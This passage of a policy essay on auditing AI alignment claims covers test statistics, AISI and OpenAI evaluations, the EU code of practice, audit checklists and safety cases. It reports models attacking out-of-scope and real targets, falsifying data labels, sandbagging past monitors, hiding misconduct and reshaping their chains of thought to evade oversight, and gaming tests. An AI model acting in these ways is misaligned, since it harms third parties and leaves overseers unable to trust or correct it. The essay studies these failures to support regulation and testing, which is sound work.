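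Suppose a tester makes *n* independent runs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 300 runs without a failure, it is 0.99%, so a model that fails almost once in 100 runs could still have passed.

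| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Runs needed if half are discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,912 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 599,144 |

The last column shows the bound if the model recognised the test in half the runs and the tester ignores those runs. With 300 clean runs, 150 remain and the bound doubles to about 2%. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the tester can tell which runs to ignore and that the model behaves in the remaining runs as it would in real use.

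Running this many tests is also expensive when each one is long. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in one AISI hacking exercise took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost about $500,000, and 1 in 100,000 about $50 million. Most alignment tests are presumably shorter and cheaper, but a regulator can't expect to rule out very rare failures by running long tasks repeatedly.

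A large enough test can support a claim of a low failure rate even when it finds some failures. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times in 54,218 simulated coding tasks. If those tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the 95% upper bound on the misconduct rate would be about 0.08%, below the limit of 1 in 1,000. But OpenAI sampled only one final turn for each task, and its employees' coding work may not resemble its customers'.

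The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario are not. If a scenario contains an unusually tempting shortcut, or an obvious clue that it is a test, all its runs share that feature. Ten runs of one scenario therefore provide less information than one run of each of ten scenarios.

A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. Five runs of each of 90 scenarios make 450 runs. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 150 independent runs, and if every run of a scenario turns out the same way, they count as 90. When no failures are observed, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.7% to 2.0% in the first case and 3.3% in the second.

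Apollo Research's test of Astra shows the same problem on a larger scale. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm that bad data would do. Those runs put the falsification rate below about 1 in 6,700, but only for that task with that explanation. They provide almost no evidence about whether Astra would falsify something else.

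AISI offers two free tools that help with these calculations. HiBayES is a statistical model that accounts for how test results are grouped, and optstop keeps a test running where results are still uncertain and ends it where they are precise enough.

### Two tests of Astra, with opposite results

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra stays within its authorised scope. OpenAI's test put an easier, off-limits target beside a very hard one. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases when it had no production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. AISI found that Astra did worse than Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed attacks on outside targets in 29.2% of cases, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

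AISI's test, reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), used the simulated hacking exercises from the first section, in which the internet seems to be on by accident. The instructions listed the networks in scope, which did not include the internet. The model could not reach any real systems. AISI switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking, ran 90 scenarios five times each and capped each run at 200 turns. Some runs ended before the model had finished, so the rates could have been higher with more time.

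OpenAI's system card gave a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, from an earlier version of AISI's test. The rate rose after AISI made the simulation more realistic. This weakens the theory that Astra attacked only because the set-up looked fake, although AISI did not test the effect of realism in isolation.

Chance doesn't explain the gap between Astra and Sol either. Even if the five runs of each scenario were identical, the sampling error would be about nine percentage points for Astra and five for Sol.

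Clearer instructions helped here too. AISI took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope and added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Without that sentence, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs in the same ten scenarios and treated an automatic reply as approval in 44%. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

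It is not clear why the two tests disagree, but their targets differed. The off-limits target in OpenAI's test was part of the exercise, while AISI's targets were outsiders' software projects on a simulated internet. OpenAI also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training, and a model could learn from this to leave a test's own systems alone without learning to avoid other people's. Neither result supports a general claim about how well the new model keeps to its scope, since a regulator who saw only OpenAI's test would conclude that it was better at this, and AISI's test alone would suggest the opposite.

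Models have also done this outside simulations. In July 2026 AISI found that agents in one of its hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations. The agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and Sol for the other two.

After that incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran the simulated test on eight models. When a model did not complete an attack, they recorded the main reason it gave in its chain of thought.

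| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
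| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Astra's 32% is about what one would expect from putting the ten worst scenarios back in with the other 90. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model that reasoned as GPT-5.5 did might well have attacked, and an auditor who recorded only the 0% would have no warning of that.

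The same investigation shows why an auditor can't rely on asking a model what it would do. AISI replayed the July incident in simulation, gradually adding evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When AISI asked Mythos 5 directly, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would harm someone real. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run. After AISI added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment had some gap between their answers and their actions, though its size depended on how AISI worded the question.

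### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can look better or worse than it is, as the first section explained. AISI now measures two forms of this recognition separately. Simulation awareness, the belief that the surroundings are fake, can make a model look worse, while awareness of being tested for alignment can make it look better.

The main remedy for models recognising tests is to make the tests more realistic. In the sabotage study, Souly and colleagues took real coding tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude Code and reran them in their improved version of Petri. They showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The best model, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from the improved version less test-like than those from the original in 74% of comparisons.

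But this worked only for ordinary tasks. The models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the situations were more sensitive than everyday coding. Realistic tools and users can't remove that clue. The clue matters less if the model would be just as likely to mistake a real sensitive task for a test, since the test would then still be a fair imitation of real use.

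A developer can get closer to everyday conditions by building tests from its own records, as OpenAI did with the 54,218 coding tasks. A judge model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Yet Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. OpenAI then removed every task in which Astra or Sol had expressed suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% before, so the difference doesn't seem to depend on expressed suspicion. This filter would miss any task in which a model was suspicious but didn't write it down.

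Current models make this harder. In AISI's scope test, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were made up. Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays of the July incident because they could not be confident in its results. Recent Claude models misbehaved less than Mythos 5 but suspected an alignment test much more often (Mythos 5 did so in 2% of runs), so AISI cannot say how much of the improvement is real.

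A model's claim that its surroundings are fake is not always sincere or correct. Astra once said a string of characters was fake because it was one character too short, but its length was correct. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated while it was attacking them. AISI therefore recommends that testers take misbehaviour seriously even if the model has said it is in a simulation. This seems right for regulators too, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

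### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging mostly threatens claims about what a model cannot do, and with them the parts of a safety case that rely on low scores.

In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which it tested in an auditing game like the hidden-objective game in the previous section. As the first section mentioned, Astra sandbagged without being detected. It did so on request, and the monitors that failed to detect it were ones OpenAI had designed for this purpose. This doesn't show that Astra would sandbag unasked. But if the monitors miss prompted sandbagging, the fact that OpenAI has seen no unprompted sandbagging is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

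A model's actions rarely show whether a mistake was deliberate, because deliberate and honest mistakes can look identical. The chain of thought may reveal the difference if the model writes down its intention. An auditor with deeper access can also train the model a little further and check whether its scores jump, as the previous section described.

A score can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. AISI has shown that raising the limit on computing power in a test changes how capable an agent appears, so a low score may only mean that the tester stopped too early. In July 2026 it also reported finding cheating, which can raise scores, in all of its cyber capability tests. Testers can deal with both problems by running tests for longer and reading the transcripts, but neither step reliably exposes a model that is deliberately holding back.

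### Chains of thought that reveal less

Most of the checks above involve reading the model's chain of thought. AISI says it could not have understood the July incident without doing so. The method works only while models write down the relevant reasoning, and Astra does this less than earlier models.

OpenAI compared Astra with Sol by having a monitor answer questions about what each model did. In some trials the monitor saw only the chain of thought, in others only the actions, and in others everything. When it saw only the chain of thought, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The main cause is that Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some almost empty, and the gap narrows when Astra writes more. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, although in one test this was only because Astra hid its misconduct less skilfully.

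OpenAI also tests how well a model can control its chain of thought, for example by telling it to reason only in lower-case letters. In reasoning texts of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. High scores are concerning because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so to mislead a monitor. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could lead it to write less.

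The best available remedy is to monitor actions together with reasoning. OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out a forbidden side task during normal coding work and to hide it from the monitors. A monitor with access to the whole record, set to flag anything doubtful, missed almost nothing. Monitors with access to only the chain of thought did much worse. OpenAI's production system fell short of the best result because Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority rating that immediately alerts the security team. Monitoring of either kind helps little with sandbagging, where the actions look innocent.

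OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so difficult misconduct should stay visible in its written reasoning for now. But Astra can do a wider range of tasks without writing any reasoning than before, and AISI's results suggest that the length of such tasks may have increased about tenfold. OpenAI is looking into monitors that read a model's activations instead of its written reasoning.

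A monitor can also fail when the model hides nothing. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and all of them favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They add that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Such a monitor needs its own evidence about what is real, such as a list of the systems in the exercise.

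### Testing one version and releasing another

Outside testers often get an unfinished model without the safeguards in the customer version. AISI, for example, got its 29.2% figure by testing Astra without its hacking filters, which would probably have blocked much of what Astra did.

By December 2026 OpenAI had also released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and results for GPT-6 Astra would not automatically apply to it. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, says that AISI's hacking exercise lasted an unexpected length of time. OpenAI responded that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards. The news report and OpenAI's response can both be true.

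The simplest remedy is to run the same tests on both versions. AISI made a limited, unplanned comparison of this kind when the pre-release version of Opus 4.5 became unavailable for one measurement and it had to use the released model. The two versions gave very similar results on other measures of evaluation awareness. This is reassuring for those two versions, but AISI did not repeat the sabotage test.

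Instructions can make a larger difference. OpenAI tested its models in mock workplaces with and without the default policy that tells them when to ask a user for confirmation. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. An auditor who tested Sol without the policy would have measured more than twice the rate its users faced, though omitting it would have made little difference for Astra.

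## What an alignment audit checklist could contain

An auditor working from memory would probably overlook some of the many ways that tests of a model's behaviour can mislead. A checklist is the usual remedy, and parts of one already exist in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and in the checklists for AI products that Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published.

### What the EU's code requires

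The European Commission released the code in July 2025. It is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The part on the most capable models, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists ten propensities as possible sources of serious risk:

- misalignment with human intent;
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights;
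- a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive;
- a tendency to make things up, spread misinformation or obscure sources;
- discriminatory bias;
- unreliable performance;
- lawlessness, meaning too little regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have;
- power-seeking, or harmful resistance to having its goals changed;
- collusion with other AI systems;
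- conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems.

The example claim about scope involves at least two of these. A model that leaves its authorised scope departs from its user's intent. If it attacks strangers' software projects, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulation, it also acts lawlessly.

Developers who sign the code must consider these propensities when they identify a model's risks, but they don't have to show that the model lacks them. They must always assess four risks, including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They define risk tiers for each by capability and may add propensities. A developer could therefore place a model in a tier without measuring its alignment. This is reasonable for a weak model, which could do little damage whatever its tendencies, but much less so for Astra. Astra can break into well-protected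 systems, so its safety depends on its safeguards and on what it tends to do.

Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model. The contents that matter most for alignment are:

- a description of the model's propensities and of the differences between its versions;
- a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave;
- detailed reasons why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
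- the relevant test results, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the access, time and other resources that internal and outside evaluators had;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for having used none;
- developments that affect safety measures, such as a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

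Five samples are enough to show a reader what a test looks like, but too few to check its result. If a model fails in one run out of 100, five random runs will include a failure only about 5% of the time. Even at the 29.2% failure rate that AISI found for Astra, five runs would include no failures about 18% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and an auditor checking an alignment claim should nearly always do so.

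The AI Office receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The public gets a summary at most. Signatories must update the report when something seriously undermines their reasons for calling the risks acceptable, such as further training, new tools, an incident or a better testing method. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. If a signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

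The code also requires tests by independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can skip these tests if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the developer must know of no difference in propensities that would materially increase the risk. The benchmarks don't measure propensities, so a developer that never looked for such a difference might still meet that last condition.

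Outside evaluators count as independent if they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially, and reach their conclusions free from its control. METR wasn't paid for its test of Claude Opus 5.5, which supports its financial independence, but Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary, which makes it harder to judge whether the conclusions were free from Anthropic's control.

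After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### Judging the written target

The specification in the model report is important for an alignment audit because an auditor can't judge whether a model behaves as intended without knowing what its developer intended. It must state the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse. It must also include the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user writes anything. The code doesn't set a required level of detail for the specification.

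Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that a specification should include every detail that could significantly affect serious risks, because its purpose is to help the AI Office judge a developer's safety measures. For instance, a rule against helping to build chemical weapons should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them. This is Chan's interpretation of the code, in a policy brief without formal peer review, and the AI Office may interpret the code differently.

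Chan also suggests looking for omissions by comparing the specification with the developer's other documents. A company that advertises how well its model works on its own presumably has intentions about autonomy, and those belong in the specification. An earlier version of Anthropic's document for Claude had no principles on autonomy.

Conflicts between principles are harder to cover. OpenAI's specification has more than 30 principles, which makes at least 435 pairs that could conflict. Chan, who puts the number above 800, would ask developers to settle only the conflicts that could significantly affect serious risks. For the example claim, the main conflict is between finishing a task and staying within unwritten limits. AISI found that Astra often treated an automatic reply as permission to go further, so a useful specification would also have to state whose approval counts.

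Chan argues that the developer should supply the system prompts for all its own products that use the model. xAI's Grok 4 had different system prompts in its chat product and its programming interface, so a single prompt would have given an incomplete picture.

### Spain's checklists for AI products

AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* include 12 checklists, each covering one requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring. The guides came out of a Spanish pilot scheme with companies. They are not binding, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reported in June that AESIA would revise them as European standards and legislation changed.

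The checklists on robustness, accuracy and human oversight directly concern how a system behaves. Those on risk management, records, monitoring after sale and serious incidents can also produce evidence about behaviour. Answers to the other five, on quality management, data governance, transparency, cybersecurity and technical documentation, may help an auditor understand a system, but they don't show what it tends to do.

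Even the robustness checklist is a poor fit for alignment. Recital 75 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, attributes harmful behaviour to limitations such as errors, faults and unexpected situations. A model that understands its limits and deliberately works round them has no obvious fault of this kind. AESIA devotes part of its robustness guide to systems that degrade over time and, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, treats cybersecurity as central to robustness. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act doesn't adequately specify what robustness means or how to assess it.

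The checklists are spreadsheets in which a company rates each suggested measure on how difficult it seems (high, medium or low) and how mature it is (AESIA, 2025). The eight maturity levels range from "not documented or implemented" to "documented and implemented", and include mixed cases and an option for measures the company considers unnecessary. The answers feed into a plan for closing the gaps. No level records whether a measure works. The tool may still be good enough for its purpose, which is to help a company plan its own compliance, but an auditor needs that information.

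The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, has a similar tool, a checklist those institutions can use to assess their own human oversight of automated decisions (EDPS, 2026). The checklist calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk is high.

Two of AESIA's ideas would suit an alignment audit. The first is to let companies propose their own measures. In the pilot, a government office accepted or rejected these proposals, and consulted outside experts before rejecting any. A regulator could treat new kinds of evidence from AI developers in the same way. The second idea is in AESIA's guide on human oversight, which has a section on "forced error". This presumably means planting mistakes to see whether the person in charge notices them. An auditor can similarly test an automated monitor by planting misconduct.

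### A checklist for alignment claims

The checklist below draws on these documents and the evidence in the previous sections. No authority has adopted it. Each item pairs a document with a test, so a developer can't satisfy the list with paperwork alone.

| Item | Document to demand | Test to run | Typical failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact claim and model version | The claim in one sentence, with the version, settings and active safeguards | Run a few of the same tests on the tested and released versions | The developer tested an earlier version or different safeguards |
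| 2. Written behaviour target | The specification and all the developer's system prompts | Give the model tasks in which two principles conflict | The target doesn't settle the conflict that matters |
| 3. Training choices that affect the evidence | Reward records, what graders saw, and any test scenarios used in training | Search the training data for the tests, then repeat them with new scenarios | Graders saw the chain of thought, or the model trained on similar scenarios |
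| 4. Test coverage and number of runs | Every scenario, run and result, including discarded ones | Recalculate the upper limit on the failure rate and compare the scenarios with real use | Many runs of a few scenarios |
| 5. Evaluation awareness | How often the model voiced suspicion in each test | Compare its behaviour in tests and in real use | The developer treats silence as proof that the model suspected nothing |
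| 6. Monitoring coverage and miss rate | What each monitor can see, and its alert rules | Plant misconduct and count how much the monitor catches | The developer reports flags but no miss rate |
| 7. Incidents in internal use | Logs of incidents and near misses, and how staff searched for them | Trace a random sample of raw records back to the logs | Staff searched only where they expected trouble |
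| 8. Independent repetition of a sample of tests | Test code, data and settings | Have an outsider rerun tests picked at random | The developer picks the tests |
| 9. Evaluators' independence and redactions | Contracts, payments and a list of everything removed from the report | Compare the full report with the published one | Readers can't tell what is missing or why |
| 10. Triggers for a new audit | A list of changes that would make the findings out of date | Compare recent updates with the list | New tools or instructions arrive and nobody repeats the tests |
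| 11. Finding that would reverse the conclusion | A statement, written before testing, of the result that would defeat the claim | Look for that result | The developer would explain away any result |

The code gives the AI Office a basis for asking about most of these items. Its rules on specifications and report updates closely match items 2 and 10. Item 11 is a stricter form of the code's duty to state when the reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. For item 8, the code requires developers to make their tests reproducible, and they can show this by sending the AI Office the test data and code.

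Items 3 and 6 go further than the code, which requires developers to describe their training method and the limits of their safety measures. The code gives a relevant example: training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later cases harder to identify. But the rules on model reports don't mention what graders saw during training or a monitor's miss rate, so an auditor would have to ask for both.

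Item 7 is only partly covered. If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must normally report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement, and later analyse the root cause. The report has to include near misses only if they form a pattern that is likely connected to the incident. A developer whose agents have often nearly caused harm could therefore have no duty to file an incident report, though it may still have to update its model report because of the near misses.

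Each checklist item also needs to show the judgement calls developers made. Martino Lena gives the example of refusals in OpenAI's capability tests of Astra. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success because the model might be able to do the task but be unwilling to. This is cautious in a capability test, but in a propensity test, counting a refusal as good behaviour could make a model look safer than the evidence allows. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of where developers make such choices, so that outsiders can compare and contest them. Regulators could add that list to the checklist without telling developers which choice to make.

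### The checklist applied to the example claim

OpenAI's published results are detailed enough to try out three of the checklist items on a hypothetical claim about GPT-6 Astra. Suppose OpenAI claimed that the model, "in Codex with the standard instructions, at the highest reasoning setting and without outside safeguards, attempts any action on this list in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of this type". Suppose it also attached the list and offered its 54,218 simulated coding tasks as evidence.

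| Item | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim and model version | The sentence fixes the version, product, setting, safeguards, actions and maximum rate | Pass |
| Test coverage and number of runs | A monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 tasks, but Astra wrote only the final turn of each | Fail |
| Evaluation awareness | Astra's reasoning showed suspicion in 9.6% of simulated runs, against 0.76% in the original records | Undecided |

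The first item passes because an auditor would know what to test. OpenAI's actual phrase, "staying within its authorized scope", would fail because it leaves almost all of that unspecified.

The second item fails even though the number of runs is large enough. The claim is about whole tasks, and an agent can act outside its scope at any step. A test of final turns gives little evidence about the steps before them, and adding another 50,000 final turns wouldn't help. OpenAI would need to run Astra on a sample of tasks from beginning to end.

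Auditors can't decide the third item with current methods. Removing the tasks in which a model expressed suspicion barely changed the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is mildly reassuring. But Astra can keep its suspicions out of its written reasoning, and nobody can yet tell how often it does.

An auditor can also use the data to get a definite answer to the last item on the checklist. The upper limit of about 0.08% on Astra's misconduct rate, from the previous section, holds only if the monitor misses nothing. If it misses more than about 16% of misconduct, the limit rises above one in 1,000 and the evidence no longer supports the claim. An auditor could rule out a miss rate that high with 95% confidence by planting only 17 cases and seeing the monitor catch them all, provided the planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones.

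AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets in 29.2% of runs. Because AISI used hacking exercises rather than coding tasks, this finding doesn't count as independent repetition or refute the narrow claim. It would refute the broader original claim, that the model "does not act outside the scope it was authorised for". A regulator should therefore check that a developer doesn't have the narrow claim audited and then advertise the broad one.

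Adding these verdicts up into a score would be a mistake. One failed item leaves the claim unproven, however many others pass, though it doesn't make the claim false. Here the auditor would conclude that OpenAI's evidence does not establish the claim, and would note which gap OpenAI could close and which it could not.

### Paperwork and safety cases

The main objection to checklists is that they reward paperwork. Developers learn to produce the right documents, and an inspector who is short of time ticks them off without running the tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The examples above support this concern. On AESIA's scale, a company could truthfully rate its monitor "documented and implemented" even if the monitor missed most misconduct, and Astra passed only one item, which required no test result.

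Safety cases are the usual alternative to a checklist. The developer divides an overall claim into smaller ones and gives an argument and evidence for each, so a reader can see why the evidence should be enough. A checklist can't show this, because it treats every item alike whether or not the claim depends on it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how AI researchers have used safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included it in their safety policies. The three researchers, at the University of York, support safety cases for frontier AI but think most of the work so far has used the name and left out much of the method.

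Their most important criticism is about timing. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. AI researchers have mostly concentrated on the decision to release a model, arguing that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers do test engines, for example against bird strikes, but they also rely on engineering decisions made throughout development. Passing tests would be a weak argument on its own for the safety of an aircraft, and it is weaker for a model that may recognise the test. However, AI developers don't yet know which training decisions reliably produce an aligned model, so they have less to include in the part of a safety case that covers development.

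They also find gaps in the arguments. One published template uses evidence to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. They also ask who decides what counts as a hazard. Some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so they might not cover a model that regularly exceeded its authority in small ways.

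None of the work on alignment safety cases that Feakins and colleagues cite had undergone formal peer review, which they attribute to how quickly the field moves. This means a regulator shouldn't treat the method's record in nuclear power or aviation as sufficient reason to accept an AI safety case. The finding doesn't show that the arguments are wrong, or that no reviewed work exists anywhere. Feakins and colleagues call their list illustrative, and two of its 13 documents are company policies, which no journal would normally review.

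Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", citing the 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research goes further and argues that safety cases make people reason worse, so developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A document that has to conclude "this is safe" gives its author a reason to leave out awkward results. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case is largely a matter of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

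One sketch of a safety case for a frontier model makes the overall claim that the model does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide different aims. The case requires controls for each hazard during development, at release and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research rather than from tests of a single real model, so the sketch shows how to organise a safety case but not whether anyone could complete one.

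The paperwork objection therefore applies to both methods, and the remedy for both is to have someone test the evidence. A regulator could combine them in four steps:

1. The developer divides its claim into smaller claims and explains how they support it.
2. The auditor applies the relevant checklist items to each smaller claim and runs the tests.
3. If a smaller claim fails or remains undecided, so does everything that depends on it alone.
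4. The auditor lists the assumptions behind the result and the changes that would reopen it.

For the scope claim, the smaller claims might be that the test tasks resemble real work, that the monitor catches most attempts, and that the model behaves in tests as it does at work. The whole claim remains undecided as long as the third does, even if OpenAI corrects the first and proves the second. OpenAI could avoid this problem by using separate evidence, such as monitored records of Astra's real work, where there is no test to recognise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* already lists eight claims beneath its "low" rating, so an auditor could start with the second step.

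Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its setting. The combined method mostly avoids this problem because the regulator fixes what the auditor will check, while the developer can still choose its argument.

Some AI researchers also want reviewers to read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Item 11 is a more modest way to get some of the same benefit, since the developer has to say in advance what would prove it wrong.

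The fourth step is to stop relying on a finding once the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, and that new releases and serious incidents should trigger fresh reviews. Things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture, could wait for periodic audits. For the scope claim, a new tool in Codex or a change to its standard instructions should suspend the finding.

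### Audit cards

Readers of an audit also need to know what the evaluator could do. An audit card is a short standard form published with the results. It records who the evaluators were, what they examined, what access and time they had, and who could change their report. Signatories to the code already give the AI Office some of this information, or have the evaluators send it directly. A public card would let customers and other researchers see it too.

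Cards for two outside investigations might look like this:

| | METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How far could the model speed up AI research? | What did OpenAI's agents do, and how did they reason and collaborate? |
| Access to the model | Programming interface | No queries to the main model |
| Time | Ten business days | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
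| Support from the developer | Access without payment in either direction | About $400,000 of free credits |
| Developer's control over the report | Could review and edit the summary before METR approved it | Could redact anything not already public |
| Outside the scope | Whether the model has particular alignment properties | How the behaviour arose in training |

The last row is probably the most useful, because a customer who saw it would not mistake METR's test of Opus 5.5 for a check on the model's alignment. Evaluators may want to be invited back, so a regulator should compare the card with the contract rather than rely on the evaluators' account of how freely they worked.

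## How the European Union supervises general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Office has been able to insist on access for audits since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The delay does not apply to newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

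The Office can monitor developers, talk to them informally, request information, test models itself and ask for corrective measures. The Commission can impose fines. By early December 2026, the Office had sent several requests for information, but the Commission had not announced any test of a model under these powers.

### The Office, the panel and the national authorities

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the products that a model's own developer builds on them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities supervise most other systems. OpenAI builds Codex on its own models, so the Office would handle a case in which Codex exceeded its authority. If a French company's coding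 agent exceeded its authority while running on an OpenAI model, a French authority would presumably examine the agent and the Office would examine the model.

Mondaq reports that the Office can inspect the provider's premises and interview people under investigation when it supervises a product. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which cover models, mention neither power. An investigation of Codex could therefore use interviews to check what OpenAI did, while an investigation of Astra alone might have to rely on documents.

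The Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts advise both the Office and the national authorities. They serve two-year terms (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the members to come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and bars them all from having a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence.

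The panel can send the Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a model. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel must have reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes on a full panel. Once the Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to use its formal powers or close the alert.

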